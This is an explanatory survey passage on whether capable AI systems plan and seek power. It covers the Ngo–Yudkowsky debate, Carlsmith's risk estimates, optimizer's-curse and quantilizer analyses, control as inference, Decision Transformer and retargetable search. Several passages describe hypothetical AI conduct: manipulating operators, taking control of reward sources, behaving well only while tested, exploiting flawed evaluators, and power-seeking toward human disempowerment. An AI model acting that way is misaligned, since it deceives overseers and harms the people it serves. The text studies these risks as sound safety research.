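A search can be powerful without ranking plans by their effects on the world, though the argument assumes otherwise. One commenter imagined a computer with unlimited speed that simulates every arrangement of 100 atoms to find the smallest working logic gate. This is an enormous search for something useful, but 100 atoms are too few to form a dangerous machine, and the search scores only what happens inside the simulation. Such a computer is impossible, but the example still shows that the argument depends on the search covering a large part of the world, which a powerful search need not do.

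Ngo's main reply to the claim that solving hard problems takes the machinery of an agent was that a system's understanding may advance faster than its agency. Humans evolved in a harsh world where they had to survive every day and compete for status, and each generation had to relearn almost everything because genes carry so little knowledge. He thought these conditions explain much of why humans seek power. Training a network on mathematics or scientific data involves none of them. A system might therefore surpass people at science while remaining poor at pursuing goals over long periods. His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but could not stay coherent for long.

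Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorized many shallow patterns, and that deeper problem-solving would transfer from one field to another, just as an AI trained to drive only red cars could also drive blue ones. He believed that doing science is more similar to taking over the world than it seems, because designing an experiment already requires searching for a set-up that will have particular effects. Developers have since trained language models to work as agents for hours at a time, so Ngo's evidence about short attention spans is no longer very reassuring. This doesn't refute Ngo, because he expected systems to lack abilities that their training did not reward, and developers deliberately rewarded this one.

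Yudkowsky supported his view by arguing that competent systems behave like maximizers. Someone who buys an item for five apples on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday and then trades the oranges for four apples has lost an apple for nothing. Yudkowsky argued that training removes choices that work against each other in this way, and that a system without such losses acts roughly as if it maximized expected utility. Shah had already questioned this kind of inference in "Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior" (2018). Any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to all others. The mathematics therefore cannot show that a coherent system pursues anything in the ordinary sense. The reasoning about apples works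 only if the system already has preferences about apples, or about something else that people would recognize as a resource. Training for difficult real-world tasks might well produce such preferences, but this is a prediction about training and doesn't follow from the theorems.

*The objective will omit what matters.* One reader of the 2021 conversation asked why human values should be harder to learn than competence, since reality is complicated too. The reader suggested that if developers reward good answers while they can still judge them, both competence and values might carry over to harder questions. The reply was that almost any demanding long-term reward encourages competence, while very few encourage the right values. Even a reward that comes close may teach the system to influence whatever produces the reward. The reader accepted the point, partly by analogy with people, whose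 values often seem to change when they gain power.

*The top plan will be harmful.* Ngo suggested that training might produce a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system able to design molecular machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never completed the thought. Whether training can keep such thoughts that weak, which is what Ngo was asking, remains open. Yudkowsky granted that it might be possible but didn't know how to do it.

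In a later exchange, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how far to trust such an abstract argument. Yudkowsky had once emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself, but deep learning then produced powerful systems without it. Ngo asked whether the argument about consequentialism might prove misleading in a similar way. Yudkowsky replied that the two ideas were very different and that consequentialism was much simpler. A simpler idea has fewer parts that can be wrong, but its simplicity doesn't show how soon it will apply to real systems, which was largely what he and Ngo disagreed about.

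### Planning as a criterion in risk reports and regulation

Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2021), includes planning among the three conditions a system must meet to be worrying. The system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research or persuasion. It must do *agentic planning*, which means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. It must also have *strategic awareness*, which means that those models represent the effects of gaining and keeping power reasonably accurately.

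Carlsmith's conditions exclude most of the awkward cases, including Google Maps and Stockfish. They add a connection to action and a model of the wider world, both of which seemed to be missing from the criterion of internal search alone.

He then estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 in six steps, each conditional on the ones before.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building systems that meet the three conditions becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
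| Developers have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is about 5%, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%. Unlike the argument from search alone, the table includes the possibility that developers won't build systems that plan, or will notice that a planner is misaligned.

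In "Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents", published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues propose a law centred on planning. They define a *long-term planning agent* as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. Their main examples are systems trained by reinforcement learning to collect reward over long horizons. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind has a reason to secure its reward by taking control of whatever provides it, and to stop people from interfering. They argue that testing can't establish that such an agent is safe, because a capable one might recognize the test and behave well until it is over. They therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building such agents above a certain level of capability, and that developers report the resources used to build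 them.

This rule depends on what the developers designed the algorithm to do, which an inspector can read from the training code without looking for search inside the network. It would therefore cover a network trained on long-term rewards even if the network had learned only reflexes, and it might miss one that had developed a planner by accident while training for another purpose. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is broader and weaker. It lists long-horizon planning, however it arises, among the capabilities that developers should consider when they assess systemic risks.

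## Objections to picturing an AI as picking the highest-rated plan

The argument about dangerous search assumes that a machine rates many candidate plans and picks the highest-rated one. An *argmax planner* is an idealized agent that always does this, and AIXI is the extreme case. Some people who expect advanced AI to plan still reject this picture. They think that picking the highest-rated plan creates its own hazard, and that a trained system might plan without doing it.

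### Why the best-rated plan disappoints

Suppose a machine rates 100 plans that are all worthless. Each rating differs from the true value, zero, by a random error from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No single rating is biased, but the machine picks the highest-rated plan, which is the one with the largest upward error. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives 5.015 as the average gap between the highest and lowest of 100 such errors. The highest averages half of that, so the machine overrates its choice by about 2.5 on average. For a million plans, the figure is about 4.9, using a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

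*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows that it doesn't require the plans to be equally good. The chosen plan's rating is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher. The machine therefore overrates its choice by at least as much as it overrates the best plan, whose rating error is zero on average.

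The optimizer's curse weakens when the plans differ in true value. With three equally good plans, the chosen plan is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average falls to 0.54, a figure Smith and Winkler first published as 0.22 and corrected in 2007. At three standard deviations apart, it is only 0.07, because the machine then picks the best plan 98% of the time.

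Their remedy is to combine each rating with a prior estimate of how good such plans usually are. Suppose true values average zero with a standard deviation of 1. A rating of 3 whose error also has a standard deviation of 1 should shrink to 1.5. A rating of 4 whose error has a standard deviation of 3 should shrink to 0.4, so the plan with the lower rating is the better choice.

Random error alone, however, gives little reason to fear a planner. If all the ratings are equally unreliable, correcting for the error shrinks them by the same factor and keeps their order, so the top-rated plan is still the best choice, although it is less good than it looks. The overrating also grows slowly, since ten thousand times as many plans only about doubled it.

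### Plans that fool the evaluator

Now suppose one of the million plans is as worthless as the others but gets a rating of 1,000 because it exploits a flaw in the evaluator. A machine that rates 100 plans at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across it, but one that rates all million is certain to pick it, and the overrating rises from 4.9 to 1,000.

A machine can also look for such plans deliberately, which it can't do with random errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit an evaluator when it has an incentive to, for instance because the evaluator's output is used to train it. Exploits are less likely when the system's goal has little to do with that output.

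Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, and Garrett Baker centred a critique on this problem in "Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs" (2022). An adversarial input is one that makes a system go wrong, usually because somebody designed it to. They consider a design in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" rates them, say by how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the designers succeed in making the actor care only about its grades, it has a motive to find plans that fool the grader. Smith and Winkler's remedy doesn't solve this, because it needs a correct prior and correct error estimates, and a very wide search will find the flaws in those too.

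Turner and Baker think an easier goal would hardly help. A superintelligent actor searching over real-world plans would exploit even a grader for planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe, because the actor aims for a high grade and doing the task is only one way to get it. This differs from the worry that an objective will omit something people care about, since everyone may agree on what a planted flower is.

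### Two children

Turner and Baker illustrate the point with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. In one version, she makes him care about doing what she *would evaluate* as hard work and good behaviour, and in the other, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well. At first the two boys act alike. As the first boy gets cleverer, he notices that her crush on his gym teacher makes her slightly overrate any plan involving the gym, so he spends more time there. Much later, he discovers that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees would make his model of her return a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second boy has no reason to look for such plans.

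In a follow-up, "Don't align agents to evaluations of plans" (2022), Turner says he has no objection to planning. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is comparing plans by a rating, but he does it to have a good day, not to find whatever plan he would rate highest. Turner also doesn't object to rewarding a robot for touching diamonds in training, because reward shapes a system's habits without necessarily becoming its goal.

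The second boy in Turner's story also plans. He arrives at school, hears his friends discussing a video game, and predicts that he will still be thinking about it in his maths lesson. He realises that leaving them would prevent this, so he walks off to ask another boy about the homework. He has predicted a future he dislikes and chosen an action to change it, without ranking every way the morning could go.

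A forum user called tailcalled objected that this boy can make the same kind of mistake. The boy might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that surgery would cure his distraction, and ask a friend to operate on his brain. Turner agreed that the boy could overrate such a plan and die as a result, but claimed that only the first boy searches for such errors.

### Values as learned influences

Turner's account of the second boy relies on *shard theory*, which he developed with Quintin Pope and which Millidge had linked to amortized systems. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner imagines that a liking for candy consists of a few thousand small rules formed by past rewards. One rule might make getting candy a subgoal when a person is hungry and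 the plan they are forming passes near some. Another might make them salivate when they hear the word "candy". Deleting the salivation rule would not stop them from liking candy.

An argmax planner is much more sensitive to rating errors than an agent driven by shards, because one overrated plan among trillions can determine what it does. Shards don't have to rate every conceivable plan. In Turner's words, "values steer optimization; they are not optimized against." Shards influence which plans come up, which get more thought and when the thinking stops.

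A system's values can also guide its decisions about what to think about next. Suppose a machine that values diamonds considers examining in detail a plan to build a highly persuasive superintelligence. During that examination, the imagined superintelligence might persuade the machine to give the plan an enormous rating. But the machine can predict that being persuaded would not produce diamonds, so it gives a low rating to examining the plan and never begins. Turner concludes that a system able to reflect on its own thinking would try to limit the optimizer's curse.

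That conclusion holds only if the machine can recognize a misleading line of thought before following it, which may be difficult when the flaw is subtle. Turner also presents his detailed story of the schoolboy as speculation. He and several colleagues later looked for context-triggered influences in a small maze-solving network, but the essays argue mostly from examples of human thought.

### Does the problem come back?

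Turner sketched a program for a planner of the second kind. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, and accepts a change if its world model predicts that the change would lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Rohin Shah, who discussed the essay with him, thought the program looked like an ordinary consequentialist because it proposes plans and keeps whatever gets a higher score. He asked why it didn't count as an actor trying to please a grader.

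Turner answered that the two kinds of system would propose different changes. Training that rewarded diamonds would instil a habit of proposing ways to make diamonds, while training that rewarded high grades would instil a habit of studying the grader. He admitted that he had no precise definition of the difference. Shah replied that the design's safety then depends on its training history, which Turner's argument had largely left out. The mother might aim for a boy who values hard work but get one who values challenges instead, and who enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Shah's reply is perhaps the most damaging, because it applies to any source of good values.

 

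Another commenter argued that Turner had only moved the conflict out of sight. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and the machine learns a slightly different idea of a diamond. The machine then finds what it considers a clever way to make a great many diamonds, but the programmer considers it an exploit. Turner had answered a similar point by saying that a child who likes mocha isn't searching for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. That is a fair description of motives, but if an imitation is easier to make and fits the machine's idea of a diamond, a strong search for efficient plans will still tend to find it.

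A third reply concerns more capable systems. One commenter imagined the second boy on a tropical island, where he has to take his lessons online while his grandmother bakes him cakes. Because the old triggers for hard work are gone, he has to adopt "work hard" as an explicit goal and plan for it in an unfamiliar place. The commenter expected mature systems to do this with all their values, and eventually to combine them into a single objective that they maximize everywhere. On this view, shard theory describes a temporary stage in the development of capable systems.

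Someone else responded that the decision to adopt the goal would itself come from the boy's existing shards. Few people who take up a moral philosophy give up their earlier attachments, and a machine with many values might not risk them on one formula. Both sides argued from what people are like, and neither had evidence about machines more capable than people.

### Sampling from the top

A planner can also be designed not to pick the highest-rated plan. Jessica Taylor's "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization" (2016) proposes choosing at random among the better plans. A *quantilizer* needs a base distribution, which gives each plan a probability, such as how likely a person would be to come up with it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one of those in proportion to its base probability.

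This provides a guarantee about harms that nobody thought to measure. Keeping only the top fraction q makes each remaining plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution) ÷ q.

If people's plans do $10 of unnoticed damage on average, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top-rated 1% of those plans does at most $1,000 on average. A planner that always picks the highest-rated plan has no such limit, since it may pick the most damaging plan every time.

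The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. Turner and Baker asked where that distribution and the threshold would come from, and doubted that any threshold would work if all possible plans were equally likely. Caution also limits performance. A quantilizer can reliably find a plan as good as the best one in a million only if q is about one in a million, and the expected damage can then grow a millionfold. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where a very good human plan would be enough, but the danger argument concerns tasks that need more. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee, because ten choices in a row, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely.

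The table makes a comparison using the million worthless plans, one of which fools the evaluator. All the plans have the same base probability in every row except the last.

| How the machine chooses | Chance that it picks the plan that fools the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Rates all the plans and takes the best | certain |
| Draws at random from the top 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rates 100 random plans and takes the best | about 1 in 10,000 |
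| Rates 3 random plans and takes the best | about 3 in a million |
| Takes the best of 3 from a generator that proposes the fooling plan 10% of the time | 27% |

All five machines generate plans and compare them, so a criterion based only on planning would classify them all as agents. Yet their chances of choosing the fooling plan range from certainty to almost nothing. The third machine picks the highest-rated plan it considers, but it is about as safe here as the quantilizer because it considers only a small random sample. The fifth compares only three plans, but its generator has already done much of the selecting, perhaps because training rewarded high ratings. An inspector who found a small search inside that machine would still need to know where its three plans came from.

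## Planning as inference: when prediction and control are the same calculation

If a generator proposes mostly good plans, a planner has little left to compare. In the extreme case, a system might compare no plans and only infer what a robot probably did, given that its delivery went well. Under some conditions, the answer is also what the robot should do. Prediction and planning are then the same calculation, which makes it hard to tell agents from tools by whether they plan.

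*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives a standard derivation of this result, which is called *control as inference*. Levine traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating a system's state could also solve certain control problems. In 2003, Hagai Attias proposed planning with a method from statistical sequence models. In 2006, Emanuel Todorov described a class of especially tractable problems in which choosing an action amounts to choosing the next state. Marc Toussaint adapted another approximate inference method to planning in 2009.

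### Conditioning on success

A robot passes through states s₁, s₂ and so on, and its action a in each state earns a reward r. Levine adds a variable O that equals 1 if a step went well, with probability

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)).

Since a probability can't exceed 1, the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them achieves this without affecting the result. Now suppose that every step went well. If all actions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a whole trajectory τ:

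p(τ | success) ∝ p(s₁) · Π p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) · exp(Σ r(s_t, a_t)).

The first two factors measure how likely the world was to respond to the actions this way. If each action has only one possible result, these factors are the same for all possible trajectories, so only the total reward matters. In the delivery district, the reward is minus the driving time in minutes, and the four routes are equally likely beforehand.

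| Route | Minutes | Probability given success | With rewards multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, east, north | 3 | 64.4% | 99.3% |
| East, north, east | 4 | 23.7% | 0.7% |
| North, east, east | 5 | 8.7% | under 0.01% |
| North, east, south, east, north | 6 | 3.2% | under 0.01% |

Levine shows that these probabilities maximize the expected reward plus the *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Maximizing this sum is *entropy-regularized planning*. Always taking the quickest route gives a reward of −3 and no entropy, so it scores −3. Choosing evenly among the four routes scores −4.5 + 1.39, or about −3.11. The probabilities in the third column score −3.51 + 0.95, or −2.56, which is the highest possible score. As the rewards are scaled up, entropy matters less and the result approaches always taking the best route.

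The calculation itself also looks like planning. The program works backwards from the destination with two formulas,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′) and V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a),

where s′ is the state that the action leads to. Dynamic programming, a standard planning method, uses the same first formula but replaces the second with V(s) = max_a Q(s, a). At the depot, counting only the four routes, the inference gives −2.69 for driving east and −4.69 for driving north, so the robot goes east 88% of the time. An ordinary planner gets −3 and −5, and always goes east.

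### A gamble that looks too good

The equivalence can mislead when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a safe action yields a reward of 1, while a gamble yields 3 or −3 with equal chance. The gamble's expected reward is 0, so an ordinary planner chooses the safe action. Conditioning on success gives the safe action a weight of e¹, or about 2.7, and the gamble a weight of ½(e³ + e⁻³), or about 10.1. If the two actions were equally likely beforehand, a planner that conditions on success gambles 79% of the time.

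Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of everything that happened before it, including the coin toss. Among successful gambles, the coin landed the right way 99.8% of the time. Levine explains that the calculation works as if the agent could influence chance events as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true odds. This would work for someone with Yudkowsky's outcome pump, which actually discards the futures in which the coin lands badly, but a robot without one loses half its gambles.

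Levine's repair forbids the inference from altering the dynamics. It may change the probabilities of actions, but each action's results must keep their true odds. The value of an action then becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

where E is the average over the next states. Without the repair, the program takes the logarithm of the average of exp V(s′), which lets one excellent outcome outweigh many bad ones.

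| Rewards multiplied by | Chance of gambling, plain conditioning | Chance of gambling, after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 27% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 0.7% |

Scaling up the rewards brings the repaired calculation closer to ordinary planning but makes plain conditioning worse. Levine finds the repair perhaps a bit unsatisfying at first, because it departs from straightforward inference, but then shows that it is a form of variational inference in which every candidate distribution keeps the true dynamics. Someone still has to tell the program which variables the agent controls. A pure predictor doesn't need that distinction, since actions and coin tosses are both events to predict.

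Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) found in *What type of inference is planning?* that researchers had used "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Some look for the single most probable trajectory. Others look for the best fixed sequence of actions, averaged over what the world might do. Both give the same answer as planning when no chance is involved, but otherwise they leave out the agent's ability to react to what it sees. Suppose the last block of South Street is closed half the time, and the robot can see the barrier only from Second Street. The best sequence fixed in advance goes up Second Street and takes four minutes. A robot that looks before turning takes three minutes if the block is open and four if it is closed, an average of 3.5.

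"What Type of Inference Is Planning?" concludes that planning is a distinct type of inference and presents an approximate method for it. On 5,000 small random problems, this method beat the older types of inference when chance played a large part, but exact versions of the older types did better when chance played a small part. In another test, an agent could give up some reward to make its environment require less reaction to events. The new method left the environment unchanged and earned a reward of 1, while a method that planned as if it couldn't react made the change and earned 0.33.

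A method that allows for reactions can still favor risky actions. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues score a policy by (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], where R is the total reward and λ sets how strongly the score favors risk. At λ = 1, the gamble scores 2.3 and the safe action scores 1. The gamble's score falls below 1 when λ drops below about 0.24, and approaches the true average of 0 as λ approaches zero. In that limit, with an entropy term added, their formula matches Levine's repaired version. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) proposes a different modification of Levine's framework, for agents that must also learn how an unknown system behaves.

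### Asking a predictor for success

In these examples the programmers supply the odds, but a network can also learn from records what successful agents did. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on recorded sequences of states, actions and *returns-to-go*, meaning the total reward still to come. It learned only to predict the next action. A user enters the return they want, and the network predicts what an agent that went on to earn that return would do. The program carries out the action, lowers the target by the reward received, and runs the network again.

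In one demonstration, the records were random walks on a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. The network nevertheless produced shortest paths. At each point it predicted which returns were possible, the program favoured the highest, and the network then predicted an action to match, so the program never compared actions. Chen and colleagues stress that the method used no dynamic programming and call their design "fundamentally model-free".

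On nine sets of simulated walking and running data, where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, a leading conventional method, and 46.4 for plain imitation. But on the Atari game Qbert, Decision Transformer scored 15 and Conservative Q-Learning 104. Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the records. Decision Transformer was competitive with the best of these imitators in most environments, so its skill may consist largely of picking out good examples and copying them.

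It also shares the weakness of plain conditioning. If the records contain the gamble from the last example and a user asks for a return of 3, the network gambles every time, because no safe action earned 3. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows the same problem in a similar game, where the best action always earns 1. Even when the user asks for exactly 1, the predictor gambles a third of the time, because some gambles in the records also earned 1. More data does not help, because the predictions are already correct.

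*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) concludes that the approach is unlikely to be a general solution but shows promise where results are certain and the recorded behaviour is good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that predictors trained this way cannot work backwards to combine parts of different records, as dynamic programming does. Suppose one recorded robot drove from the depot to Second Street and then got lost, while another started at Second Street and reached the customer quickly. A planner can join the two good halves, but a predictor asked for a three-minute delivery from the depot has no example of one, although it might guess correctly by generalizing.

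Several fixes resemble Levine's. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) separates what the agent controls from what it doesn't, so that asking for success doesn't mean assuming good luck. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) addresses games with both chance and an opponent by relabeling the recorded trajectories before training. The target return must still be chosen carefully, and *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that asking for one that is much too high or too low generally impairs performance.

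*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces the failures with luck to a mismatch between the definition of success and what people actually want. If the two agree, conditioning on success improves behaviour cautiously. Suppose a robot chooses equally often between two actions, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 50%. The better action accounts for 54.5% of its successes. If the robot copies those proportions, its success rate rises only from 55% to about 55.5%, whereas an argmax planner would always choose the better action. A quantilizer also uses conditioning, because it samples a plan from the base distribution given that the plan is in the top fraction.

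### Reward training as a Bayesian update

Developers often adjust a language model by rewarding good replies, while penalizing it for moving too far from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed the usual objective,

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where π is the new model, π₀ the original, x a piece of text and r its reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible π is

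π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The proof rewrites the objective as J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*). Z doesn't depend on π, so maximizing the penalized reward means getting as close as possible to π*.

Suppose a model has three possible replies, dull, good and excellent, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

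| | Dull | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After training with β = 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| After training with β = 0.5 | 16% | 12% | 72% |
| With no penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Without the penalty, the model learns to give only its highest-rewarded reply. Korbak and colleagues point out this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They argue that reinforcement learning is therefore the wrong framework for this kind of training. Training on rewards without the penalty makes the text repetitive and less fluent. Some methods that only reduce a divergence, and aren't reinforcement learning, work about as well as the penalized version.

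Later work applies the result more widely. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's whole trajectories, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the penalized reward to measure how close a model has come to the ideal posterior. In practice, the equivalence is less exact. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common training algorithms only approximate this objective, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

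The result also doesn't show that a model contains an objective. Any change from π₀ to π is a Bayesian update for some reward, namely β log(π(x)/π₀(x)), as long as π gives no probability to text that has zero probability under π₀. Similarly, Shah's twitching robot perfectly maximizes a suitably chosen utility function. The reward isn't unique either, since rewards of 5, 6 and 8 would produce the same table as 0, 1 and 3. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) makes the general point that a posterior determines rewards only up to a choice of baseline.

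### Same answers, different procedures

One possible conclusion is that a predictor conditioned on success is a planner. If so, the criterion fails, because a system that "only predicts" can do everything a planner does. The mathematics supports this as a claim about inputs and outputs, at least where the results of actions are certain or the calculation has been corrected for uncertainty. It also undermines the common reassurance that a language model is safe because it was built to predict text. If a user asks such a model to continue a document that begins "The following plan succeeded", an accurate prediction may be an effective plan.

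But a posterior is a set of probabilities, and the equations don't specify how a system arrives at them. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, which developers can do by training the model or by sampling from the original model and discarding unacceptable replies. The same equations can also describe explicit planning. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025), for example, uses Levine's derivation with a prior policy in place of equally likely actions.

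Three delivery robots could produce exactly the route probabilities in the first table. The first works backwards over its map and assigns a value to every action. The second draws routes at random from the map and drives the first one that passes a test. Three-minute routes always pass, four-minute routes pass 37% of the time, and slower routes pass less often. This robot needs about 2.6 draws on average. The third has a network trained on many drives by the other two, so it makes one prediction at each corner instead of repeating their calculations.

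| How the robot chooses | If a street closes | If the owner wants to save fuel instead of time |
|---|---|---|
| Works backwards over the map | correct the map | change the rewards |
| Draws routes until one passes | correct the map | change the test |
| Predicts from past drives | probably collect new drives and retrain | relabel the drives by fuel and retrain |

The criterion therefore still holds as a claim about procedure. The robot that works backwards clearly plans, since it compares the predicted results of its actions, but the network does not necessarily do so. The robot that draws routes at random is harder to classify, because it searches by Newell and Simon's standard but not by a definition that requires comparison.

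Like any amortized system, a network trained only to predict may still contain a planner. For example, if its input includes a map of an unfamiliar city, it may have to work out a route to predict accurately what a successful driver would do there. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models do something similar when they anticipate later words.

The user of a Decision Transformer can choose its target return, but only in terms of what its training records measure. If those records contain only driving times, the user can ask for a three-minute delivery or a six-minute one without changing the weights, but can't ask the model to save fuel.

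## The hypothesis of a general search procedure with a replaceable goal

A trained network might contain a search with a replaceable goal, as the search robot does, even though nobody designed the search. John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) describes a *general-purpose search* procedure that takes in any of a wide range of problems and returns a plan for solving it. Anyone who found such a procedure inside a network and gave it a different problem would change what the network works towards.

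Wentworth defines the procedure by its inputs and outputs. This definition is broader than search in the sense of generating and comparing alternatives. Oliver Sourbut, a commenter, pointed out that it seems to include the standard formula for fitting a line to data. The formula gives the best line for any set of data without comparing alternatives.

### Why training might produce one

Wentworth starts with a human example, Benito, who helps run the forum LessWrong and has had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas. Benito did most of these jobs only once, so he can hardly have had a separate learned routine for each.

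A trip to the grocery store shows how such planning might work. Suppose there are a dozen stores and 40 half-hour slots in the week, which makes 480 combinations. Wentworth thinks a shopper handles one constraint at a time instead of going through them all. The shopper first considers only the calendar, because free time is scarce, and finds perhaps three open slots. Next, the shopper considers the frozen food, which has to go straight into a freezer, so only the slot just before going home will do. The shopper picks the store last, since there is one near almost any place the shopper might be. This takes about 55 checks instead of 480.

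In *relaxation*, a planner drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the answer to guide its work on the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest path a straight line, and the length of that line can serve as the distance estimate in A* search. A system that can relax problems can therefore make its own heuristics for goals it has never had before. Many heuristics also depend more on the environment than on the particular goal. For example, when someone has little free time, it helps to choose a time slot first, whether they are planning shopping, a workout or a holiday.

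Wentworth cites subgoals as a reason to expect the goal to be replaceable. A driver planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for a route to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different end point. A search procedure can call itself on this smaller problem if it accepts any end point, but not if Seattle is built in as the goal.

His last reason is compactness, which develops the argument of Hubinger and colleagues that a bias towards simple solutions favours search. One reusable procedure needs fewer weights than many special ones. The remaining weights can then take any value, so more of the possible networks contain the procedure and training is more likely to find one of them. Ivan Vendrov, another commenter, doubted this because he thought training favours small weights, which isn't the same as favouring short programs. If large networks had so many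 spare weights, he argued, people should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of ten or more, but its performance collapsed when they shrank it by more than a factor of about two. He also thought the argument from subgoals applied only to networks with loops, which standard language models lack. He was more impressed by the argument from relaxation, and the essay made him much more willing to expect something like A* in trained networks.

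### Shah's two designs

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which Wentworth wrote shortly before, proposes using such a procedure for safety. Researchers would find the search procedure and the network's own concept of the goal they want, such as the user's intention, and make that concept the search's target. This assumes that the search exists and that the network's concepts are close enough to human ones for researchers to recognize them. If the method worked, nobody would have to worry that training had produced an unintended objective. People would still have to choose the right objective, and Wentworth wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, for which a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

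Rohin Shah replied that the systems that matter probably won't contain a retargetable search. He thought the hypothesis made a very specific claim about how intelligence works and had weak arguments behind it. He added that a model that can perform 10^15 operations can't consider 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but whatever proposes those plans has already excluded nearly all the others, and changing the goal used to compare them may not change which plans are proposed. Wentworth objected that this describes brute force, which A* avoids. Shah answered that A* needs a heuristic, and that a powerful one would be so specific to its goal that engineers would have to replace it along with the goal. Wentworth replied that a heuristic can be derived by relaxing the problem, which means dropping some of its constraints. Shah then distinguished two designs.

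In one design, A* is a routine that the system calls. Other parts of the system choose a useful subgoal, turn it into a search problem with a suitable heuristic, run the routine and carry out the result. Replacing the routine's goal changes that one search but not how the system chooses subgoals. Shah thought that the main work of alignment would be in the parts that choose them.

In the other design, the whole system is A*. Its weights contain a set of possible world states, a set of actions, a way to predict what each action leads to, and one goal. It plans from the present state, takes the first step of the plan, and plans again. Shah asked why training wouldn't fill the search with shortcuts for that goal, since it serves no other. A later commenter made a similar point about the chess engine Stockfish. If it had to maximize its number of pawns instead of winning, the code that explores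 moves would still run, but its evaluation of positions and any stored table of endgame results would be useless. Learning replacements might take a new round of training.

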